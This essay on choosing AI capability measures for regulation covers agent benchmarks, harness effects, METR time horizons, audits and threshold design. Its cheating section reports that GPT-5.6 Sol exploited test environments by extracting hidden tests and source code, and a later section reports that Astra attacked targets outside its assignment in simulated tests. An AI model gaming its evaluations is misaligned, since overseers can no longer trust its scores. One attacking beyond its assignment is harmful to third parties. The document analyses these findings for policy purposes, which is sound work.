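ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day.

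The two runs used different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. Testers can also set how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
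|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law with an 80% threshold would have covered Astra based on every score in the right-hand column and none in the left. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a regulator could not have identified the weaker set-up from how much the tester spent.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%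 to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its result.

News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra led by 55 points on that harness, rather than the 92 points implied by the news reports.

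ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about what people could do with a released model should care more about the second result, since customers can use those features too. But the company then supplies part of the test, and under a licensing rule it would have a reason to make that part weak so that its model scores lower.

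The harness doesn't always matter this much. METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the products did no better, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A regulator can't know in advance which models will be sensitive to the harness, so it would have to test each new model with several.

### Agents that cheat

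A model taking MMLU can only choose one of four letters, but an agent with access to a computer may be able to find the answers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on what it did with the runs in which Sol had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
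| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

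None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have found an easier way. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although its skill at getting round the test might itself worry a regulator. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

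A trigger set at 24 hours would have exempted Sol under METR's usual rule and covered it under the other two. In a licensing law, the usual rule would also reward the wrong behaviour, because cheating lowers a model's score. A developer who trained its model to stop cheating might raise the score above the trigger.

### Scores earned by a shortcut

Cheating is one case of a wider problem that Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a failure of protocol validity. A test has protocol validity if an agent can't earn the score without the ability being tested. This depends on the whole set-up, including which files the agent can read, what feedback it gets and how the software awards points. In a typical failure, the agent uses a shortcut that the set-up exposes and gets credit for an ability it didn't need. An exposed answer file doesn't distort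 the score if the agent never uses it.

Shao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to look for such failures in the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks, and required it to cite evidence from the record for each finding. They compared its judgements with their own on 53 runs. It had flagged 31 of these, two wrongly, and had missed 9 of the 38 runs where they had found failures, so the overall counts may be too low.

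The worst results came from Frontier Science, a test of scientific research, where agents had used a shortcut in 67.0% of passing runs, mostly by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. The share was almost the same on AutoLab (24 of 36 runs) but no higher than 21.7% on any other test. Five sets of runs had no failures, though four of these came from internal tests that outsiders can't easily check.

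The rates for five well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, because the researchers selected suspicious runs beforehand. They could measure the effect on the score in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, WildClawBench gave full marks for an empty submission. These five cases don't show how large the error usually is.

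Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the law is about. If a regulator wants to know whether an agent could help someone repeat a published procedure, finding the paper is part of the task, but a run that relied on the paper is no evidence that the agent could solve a new problem.

### Tests that reject correct work

A faulty test can also make an agent look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real bugs and checks each repair automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 bugs that models often failed to fix and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 bugs, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that repaired everything correctly might score no more than about 84%.

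OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct repair, so above about 84%, a higher score may reflect memorization more than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

A harder test doesn't remove the problem. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, but Shao and colleagues found shortcuts in 14 of the 130 suspicious runs they examined. In one project the public record of changes showed the fix, and in another the agent could read the later code and the hidden tests.

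### Too few long tasks

To find the limit of what a model can do, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. It is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

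The estimates become imprecise well before that point. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. Time horizons doubled about every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the interval spans about 17 months of progress.

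Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR pays skilled people to attempt most tasks so it can time them. New tasks also change the results for old models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to just over three and a half hours. A correction in March brought METR's recent estimates back down. A three-hour trigger would have exempted GPT-5 in 2025, covered it in January 2026 and perhaps exempted it again in March, although the model had not changed.

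Requiring a higher success rate would keep METR's tasks hard enough for longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% rate does not measure reliability and that the tasks are still hard enough at 80%. At 80%, Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of about 4 hours, two doublings short of 16 hours. At the recent pace, it would reach 16 hours in around nine months, and the same problem would return. METR says that a 99% rate would require many more tasks, all very short, and would make the results more sensitive to broken tasks.

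The right success rate to use as a threshold depends on the harm. A hacker can retry a failed attack, but an agent that pays benefits without supervision has to be right almost every time.

METR does not appear to have published a new time horizon since June, but has instead tried a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and got values from $0 to $3,300. This measure doesn't need a supply of ever longer tasks, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human work.

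### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, so that software can score them. Real work often depends on other people and on goals that change. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results are almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of people who attempted them is too small and biased.

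In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that the companies released to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths, or horizons, that he extrapolated from general capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and METR had not measured the longer horizons directly. METR says that its human times come from people new to a project, who take longer than someone who knows it well. Still, a legislator who took an eight-hour horizon to mean a day of an experienced employee's work would badly overestimate what the agent can do.

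Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked whether such tests can help a government department decide to use an agent. From research on public administration, they concluded that a suitable benchmark should:

- consist of meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do
- use realistic tasks and data
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal constraints
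- report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly

A check of 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, done with a language model, found no benchmark that met all of these criteria. Only eight covered a connected process specific to the public sector. About a fifth of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

The language model classified papers imperfectly. It labeled 27% of a sample of papers as testing connected processes, while the researchers labeled 9%. Including more papers on this criterion makes it less likely that the model missed a good benchmark. But it labeled fewer papers than the researchers did as concerning the public sector, so it may have missed a few there.

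These results count against using today's benchmarks to approve an agent for work such as handling benefit claims. They matter less for a law about dangerous models, because a test of hacking ability doesn't need to measure fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues' example of a well-built process test is itself a hacking test, AutoPenBench, in which an agent breaks into a computer system through five connected stages.

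### The case for agent tests

Agent tests can still distinguish between models that MMLU can't, such as the six in Qin and colleagues' study that had nearly equal MMLU scores. Three recent OpenAI models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. A different harness gives different scores, but a regulator who used the same one throughout would have had advance warning of a large change.

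An imprecise measurement is a problem only when the threshold falls within its range of uncertainty. The lowest plausible time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, about 85 times GPT-4's. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower limit is also 5 hours under METR's strictest rule on cheating. Both models are clearly above a one-hour trigger. A trigger that low would soon cover every leading model, which is acceptable if it requires only further testing.

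A rule that fixed the test protocol would settle many disputes in advance. It would have to specify the version of the tasks, the permitted harnesses, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, the budget and how to treat cheating. METR already runs each task six times, and several people review the runs that its software flags as suspicious. Where high scores trigger legal duties, the law could count the best result from a short list of harnesses, as with MMLU prompts. Shao and colleagues also recommend that testers keep full records of each run and repeat the audit whenever the tasks, agents or harnesses change, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

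Independent testers help, but they currently work on the companies' terms. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review concerned confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers.

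The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies. One evaluation takes METR at least a week or two, and by August it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A research group may skip a model when it is busy, but a legal tester would need enough staff to test every model the law covers, as well as a right of access and a right to publish.

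### Limiting agency itself

Another proposal is to stop measuring how well agents perform and measure how strongly they act as agents. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that existing benchmarks mix up intelligence with agency. They divide agency into three parts:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
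- **Independent operation:** how far it proceeds without asking a person.
- **Goal persistence:** how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph would train simple formulas, known as probes, to measure persistence and the other two traits from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it works. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect how a model classified its user by age or education, and had then changed the classification by changing the activations. An operator could choose a level from −1 to 1 on an "agency slider", and the software would keep adjusting the activations until the probe's reading matched.

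If this worked, regulators could require tests of agency before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses such as power grids, and ban systems above a maximum level. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. A company could sell a very capable model that asks before it acts, which a limit on capability would not allow. The probes might also be harder to fool than a test of behaviour, since a deceptive model can more easily control what it writes than what happens inside it.

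Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and say that their approach still needs validation. Even accurate probes would miss a lot, because much of an agent's persistence comes from its harness. Suppose a model has a low setting and gives up after its first failed attempt. A few lines of code can restart it a thousand times, each time with an instruction to try something else. The whole system then keeps pursuing its goal, while the probe still shows a low value. Anyone who can download the model's weights could also remove the slider. The proposal is therefore better suited to companies that run both the model and the harness than to openly released models.

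### Which jobs agent tests can do

Agent tests can already inform officials, who can learn something by comparing 62.7% with 99.9%. The tests can also trigger further testing if the threshold is low enough that measurement errors rarely matter.

For a legal trigger, an agent's success on a test is better evidence than its failure. If an agent completes a simulated attack on a network, and a reviewer confirms that it didn't use a shortcut, it can complete that attack at least sometimes. If it fails, someone with a better harness may still succeed with the same model. A regulator can therefore use agent tests to add models to the group that needs close examination, but a poor result alone shouldn't be enough to remove one.

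If a licence or a ban had depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's exact score, a court would have had no good way to choose between 11.3 and 71 hours unless the law had already settled the method.

Agent tests are also unsuited to deciding which models a law covers. Like MMLU scores, their results are available only once there is a model to test, and a single ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra cost $17,000 or more.

Tests of agents are more promising for showing that a particular product meets its legal requirements. The law then applies to the model and its harness together, not the model alone, so the tester can use the harness that the product ships with. Good tests for each use are still missing, and Rystrøm and colleagues' search suggests that governments will have to commission many of these themselves.

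## How should a regulator choose what to measure?

A regulator should decide which harm it wants to prevent and how it will use the score before it chooses a measure. CAIP did the reverse in its 2023 draft, choosing MMLU because the law needed a concrete number.

### What each job requires

Developers need to know early whether a law covers them. The measure that decides this must be available before training, cheap to apply and hard to distort. It doesn't have to be very accurate, because a harmless model can be exempted after later tests. The threshold for coverage should be low, because a dangerous model that the law misses may never undergo those tests, which is a worse error than covering a harmless one.

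A measure that triggers a duty needs validity most of all, since the duty may be expensive and there may be no further test to correct a mistake. The measure must also be hard for a company to lower on purpose, because the company gains by scoring low. A false positive does more harm if the duty is a ban, which takes away the whole product, than if the duty is to lock up the model's weights, which requires only some extra security.

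When a company uses a score as evidence of compliance, it wants to pass, so the regulator has to guard against inflated scores. The test should cover what the law requires, be run on the product that customers will get, and produce the same result when different testers run it. It can be run late, because the product already exists, but it has to be affordable if small companies must take it too.

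Officials who only want to follow progress can accept a rougher measure, as long as someone updates it often. They can also compare several measures instead of relying on one.

### Comparing the measures

These ratings are judgements about how well each measure would help a regulator find dangerous models:

| | Knowledge score | Training compute | Combined score | Agent test | Test of a specific danger |
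|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | Low: mostly tests recall | Low: equal compute can produce different skills | Medium: tracks general strength but hides single skills | Medium: tests action, but on tidy tasks | High, if the tasks resemble the harm |
| **Available in time** | No: needs a trained model | Yes: developers plan it in advance | No: needs a trained model | No: needs a trained model and often weeks of work | No: needs a trained model and a test that experts have already built |
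| **Cost** | Low: under $100 for a full MMLU run | Very low: companies already count it | Medium: several tests, and more if they include agents | High: one run can cost over $17,000 | High: needs specialists and secure facilities |
| **Resistance to distortion** | Low: a weak prompt lowers it and memorised answers raise it | High: staying below the line usually means a weaker model | Medium: a company must fail several tests at once | Low: harnesses and cheating change the result | Medium: outsiders can check, but need the company's help |
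| **Ease of updating** | Low: a harder test has a different scale | Medium: the number is easy to change but hard to choose | High: testers can replace old benchmarks | Low: long tasks are slow to build | Low: each new threat needs new tasks |
| **Likelier error** | Covers harmless models | Misses efficient models, and covers more harmless ones each year | Misses specialised models | Misses models tested with a poor harness | Misses dangers that nobody thought to test |

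Compute is the only measure available before training, and tests for a specific danger come closest to measuring the harm itself. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide which developers must have their models tested, then use the results to decide what those developers must do.

Most of the validity entries would change if the tests were used for a different purpose. For example, an agent test built from a department's own casework could be excellent evidence that a product is fit for that department, but it would provide no evidence about weapons.

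### Matching the threshold to the purpose

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat a threshold as a compromise between what ought to bring more scrutiny and what people can actually measure. They distinguish four kinds, each with a precedent outside AI:

- **The developer:** US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping certain injury records.
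- **The cost of the model:** the closest precedent is a clean-air programme that requires permits for plants emitting more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
- **The model itself:** a test of whether it can find software flaws would resemble the laboratory test that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.
- **Its impact:** the EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

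Bommasani and colleagues would by default match the threshold to the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to protect start-ups, they can exempt small companies. If they fear misuse, they should use results from tests of the abilities that criminals would need.

Bommasani and colleagues then add three practical checks: when the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The last check matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a law doesn't apply to them. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies, which led to widespread "null compliance".

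*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against ordinary company-level thresholds, such as head count. DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be trying AI out. California's SB 53, enacted three months later, still uses revenue to decide which developers have the strictest duties. Revenue is a sensible test for sparing companies that can't afford to comply, but not for finding dangerous models.

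The most useful advice on benchmarks is that regulators should be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. If they could only have raised CAIP's MMLU threshold from 70% to 80%, MMLU would have stayed in the law after it had stopped separating leading models.

### Starting from a described harm

In their own safety policies, AI companies mostly choose what to measure by starting from a threat. Nine of the 12 policies that METR compared in December 2025 set capability thresholds. To set a threshold, a company describes how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, works out what the model would have to be able to do, and then looks for tests of that ability.

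The resulting thresholds are easier to connect to harm than an exam score. One of Meta's thresholds covers a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-secured software, work that would take expert teams a month or more. The coding company Magic asks whether its model would cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Both thresholds need a lot of interpretation before anyone can test a model against them. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while risk assessment is still developing.

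The EU's Code of Practice allows this approach but requires a company's risk tiers to be measurable. At least one tier must describe dangerous capabilities that the company's model does not yet have.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is an example of this approach. Under the company's definitions for hacking, which METR quotes, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

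OpenAI acted before it was sure that its model Astra was Critical in cyber security. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule this out, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cyber security, according to its own *Path to Astra*.

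Outside evidence followed on 28 September from the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked the models to make these attacks, so the figures reflect what they tend to do as well as what they can do. A simulation also can't establish that Astra would succeed against many hardened real systems, which is what the definition requires.

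Despite the designation, OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. A single cutoff score on a test like MMLU would have allowed only a yes or a no. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether Astra met it and chose the consequences, and it had plenty of room to interpret words such as "many" and "hardened".

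### Combining capability and safety tests

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a dual trigger for the EU's AI Act. Regulators would consider both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which test whether it behaves harmfully or helps with particular dangers. Like the combined-score proposal, this one comes from an outside study for the Joint Research Centre.

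The proposal leaves open whether a model must fail both kinds of test or only one. Suppose a capability test flags 80% of dangerous models and a safety test flags 70%. Each also flags 10% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent. If failing either test is enough, the regulator catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94% of the dangerous models but also 19% of the harmless ones. If a model must fail both, the regulator catches only 56% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones. Acting on either result suits a duty to do more testing, while requiring both suits a restriction that would do serious harm if imposed by mistake.

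Vanschoren would test in two stages to save money. Every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored above a threshold, or that developers intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would undergo expensive tests of weapons knowledge or hacking. An expert group would review the benchmarks and thresholds, probably every six months.

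This arrangement partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger, which is to find dangerous models that are not among the strongest. A mediocre model trained heavily on hacking but sold as an ordinary coding assistant might pass the first stage and never take the hacking test. Asking developers about specialised training data would solve much of this problem.

Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the safety benchmarks for cyber security fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Those results are useful for a product that a company controls, but they don't apply to a stolen copy once someone has removed its safeguards.

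### Who sets and updates the measure

In 2026 two AI companies and a think tank made different proposals for the United States. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body. Anthropic (2026) would have an agency oversee outside evaluators. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to direct CAISI to define frontier models by their capabilities.

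| Proposal | Who sets the measure | How it changes | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, working with developers and other experts | CAISI updates its standards as evidence comes in | The developer publishes the findings and its response, but may still release the model |
| Anthropic | The law sets compute and money thresholds; developers and outside evaluators assess the risks | The agency reviews who is covered at least once a year | Options include fines and a ban on releasing further models |
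| Center for Data Innovation | CAISI, after consulting companies | CAISI follows a regular update process | The proposal concerns only the definition |

Anthropic would start with developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. Maldonado would use a capability threshold from the start. That is the better aim, but CAISI would first need tests good enough to support a legal definition.

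*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan, argues that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan's example is a measure of how far AI systems can improve themselves. CAISI would formally write it, but with the companies' help and using measurements they supply. Khan would let companies contribute but require CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say.

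Anthropic's plan drew similar suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The plan's thresholds would exempt small companies, which weakens the charge, but a growing rival would face the costs as soon as it crossed them.

Updating takes time under any of these plans. Khan points out that an American agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons to change binding rules. OpenAI went from its first launch treated as High in cyber security to its first Critical model in about seven months, so even a yearly review could come too late. A law could reduce the delay by requiring the full procedure only for the harm to be measured and the testing principles, and letting the agency replace individual tasks within those limits.

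The rule for missed deadlines also affects which error is more common. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time or staff. A dangerous model could then be released untested because the agency was busy. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would briefly delay the release of a harmless model.

### A rule for protecting model weights

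Suppose a government wants developers to protect their models' weights better once the models become good at hacking. A developer's filters and monitoring do little against a thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines. Apart from the legal definitions and the proposals named, the details and numbers here are invented.

The government takes its definition of harm from California's SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Attacks that shut down several hospitals at once could qualify.

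In one threat scenario, a criminal gang with moderate skills steals a model and has it attack hospital networks. The gang can afford to run the model many times but has no leading experts. These details determine what the regulator should test, because a hostile state with its own hackers would need much less help from the model.

In this task, the agent starts with one employee's password and must take control of the server that holds patient records. The network has up-to-date software and a monitoring system that can shut the agent out.

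Government testers build 50 simulated networks, keep them secret and give the model one attempt at hacking each. They switch off the model's safeguards, use the best of several approved harnesses and set a budget that a hacking gang could afford. A reviewer checks each success for shortcuts. Because the tests are expensive, the regulator requires them only for models above a compute threshold and smaller models trained specifically for hacking.

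The government decides that a 20% success rate is dangerous. At that rate, a gang that attacked ten hospitals would get into at least one about 89% of the time. But criminals might find a better harness than the testers did, so the rule needs a safety margin. If a better harness could double the success rate, the rule should catch any model that succeeds at least 10% of the time in the test.

Chance also matters with only 50 attempts. If the trigger is two successes, a model with a true rate of 10% escapes when it gets none or one, which happens with a probability of

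0.9^50 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 ≈ 3.4%.

A much weaker model, with a true rate of 1%, would still set off the trigger about 9% of the time. That is acceptable here because a false positive leads to a requirement for better security rather than a ban.

Doubling may be too small an allowance, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. To allow for tripling, the trigger would have to catch a model with a true rate of 6.7%, and a single success would have to set it off. It would then miss such a model about 3% of the time, but it would also cover the 1% model about 40% of the time.

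A company that reaches the trigger must limit access to the weights, guard against dishonest staff as well as outside hackers, and regularly pay experts to try to break in. Anthropic proposes such a security programme for all the developers its plan covers. The protection has to begin during development, since a thief can steal a model months before its release. A company can't meet these requirements if it publishes the weights, so the rule would in effect ban open release above the trigger. Legislators should debate that consequence openly, because it makes a false positive far more harmful to developers of open models.

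Testers retest each covered model every six months, because new harnesses can make the same weights more dangerous. They also retest after a major update or a serious incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar mix of scheduled and event-triggered reviews, because a finding can go out of date within days or weeks.

The company receives the records of the successful attacks and has two weeks to point out errors, such as a network that lacked a software update. If it still disagrees, it can ask a court for a fast review, an option Anthropic also lists. The protection stays in place throughout the appeal, because a few weeks of unnecessary security do far less harm than a theft that nobody can undo.

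If an objection succeeds, the testers replace the faulty attempt with a new one. The company should not get a new test each time it fails. If it could take ten tests and count only the best result, a model with a 10% success rate would pass about 29% of the time instead of 3.4%. Researchers and employees should also be able to request a retest if they find that a model can do more than it did in the test.

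### Predictability

Critics can object that this rule relies too much on experts. A company can look up a number in a statute before it invests, but it can't know what a committee will consider a realistic hospital network. Mowshowitz's worry about officials who favour insiders applies here too.

In the example, the government makes most of the judgements before anyone tests a particular model. It can publish the scenario, the success rate and the approved harnesses, take comments, and then apply them to everyone. Anthropic suggests also limiting the agency to acting on listed violations rather than on its own view of the risk. But one of those violations is a finding that a model poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe, so the evaluator would have to judge the risk instead of the agency.

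A benchmark score can also be less predictable than it looks, as Claude Instant's two MMLU scores showed. Companies do have a strong claim to know for certain whether a law applies to them, and measuring compute can give them that certainty.

### Companies that grade themselves

Developers currently do much of the evaluation of their own models. The final laws in California and New York made outside evaluation optional, while Illinois requires it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Federal testing before release is voluntary.

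*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would choose their own metrics, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Some contributors have an interest in the idea because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, but the conflict it addresses is real.

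Outside auditors don't help much if they apply the company's own standard. Khan notes that the yearly audit in OpenAI's plan would check whether a developer follows the framework it wrote, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Companies may also look for lenient auditors. Anthropic would counter this by rating evaluators and perhaps assigning highly rated ones at random.

Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers. This might be quicker than building an industry of private assessors. The government would have to hire people from the laboratories it assesses, at lower pay, and would need rules on conflicts of interest. Government testing suits secret networks, because a private tester with several clients has more opportunities to leak them. The company's own results would still be useful. If its engineers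 made more successful attacks on the model than the government did, the higher figure should count.
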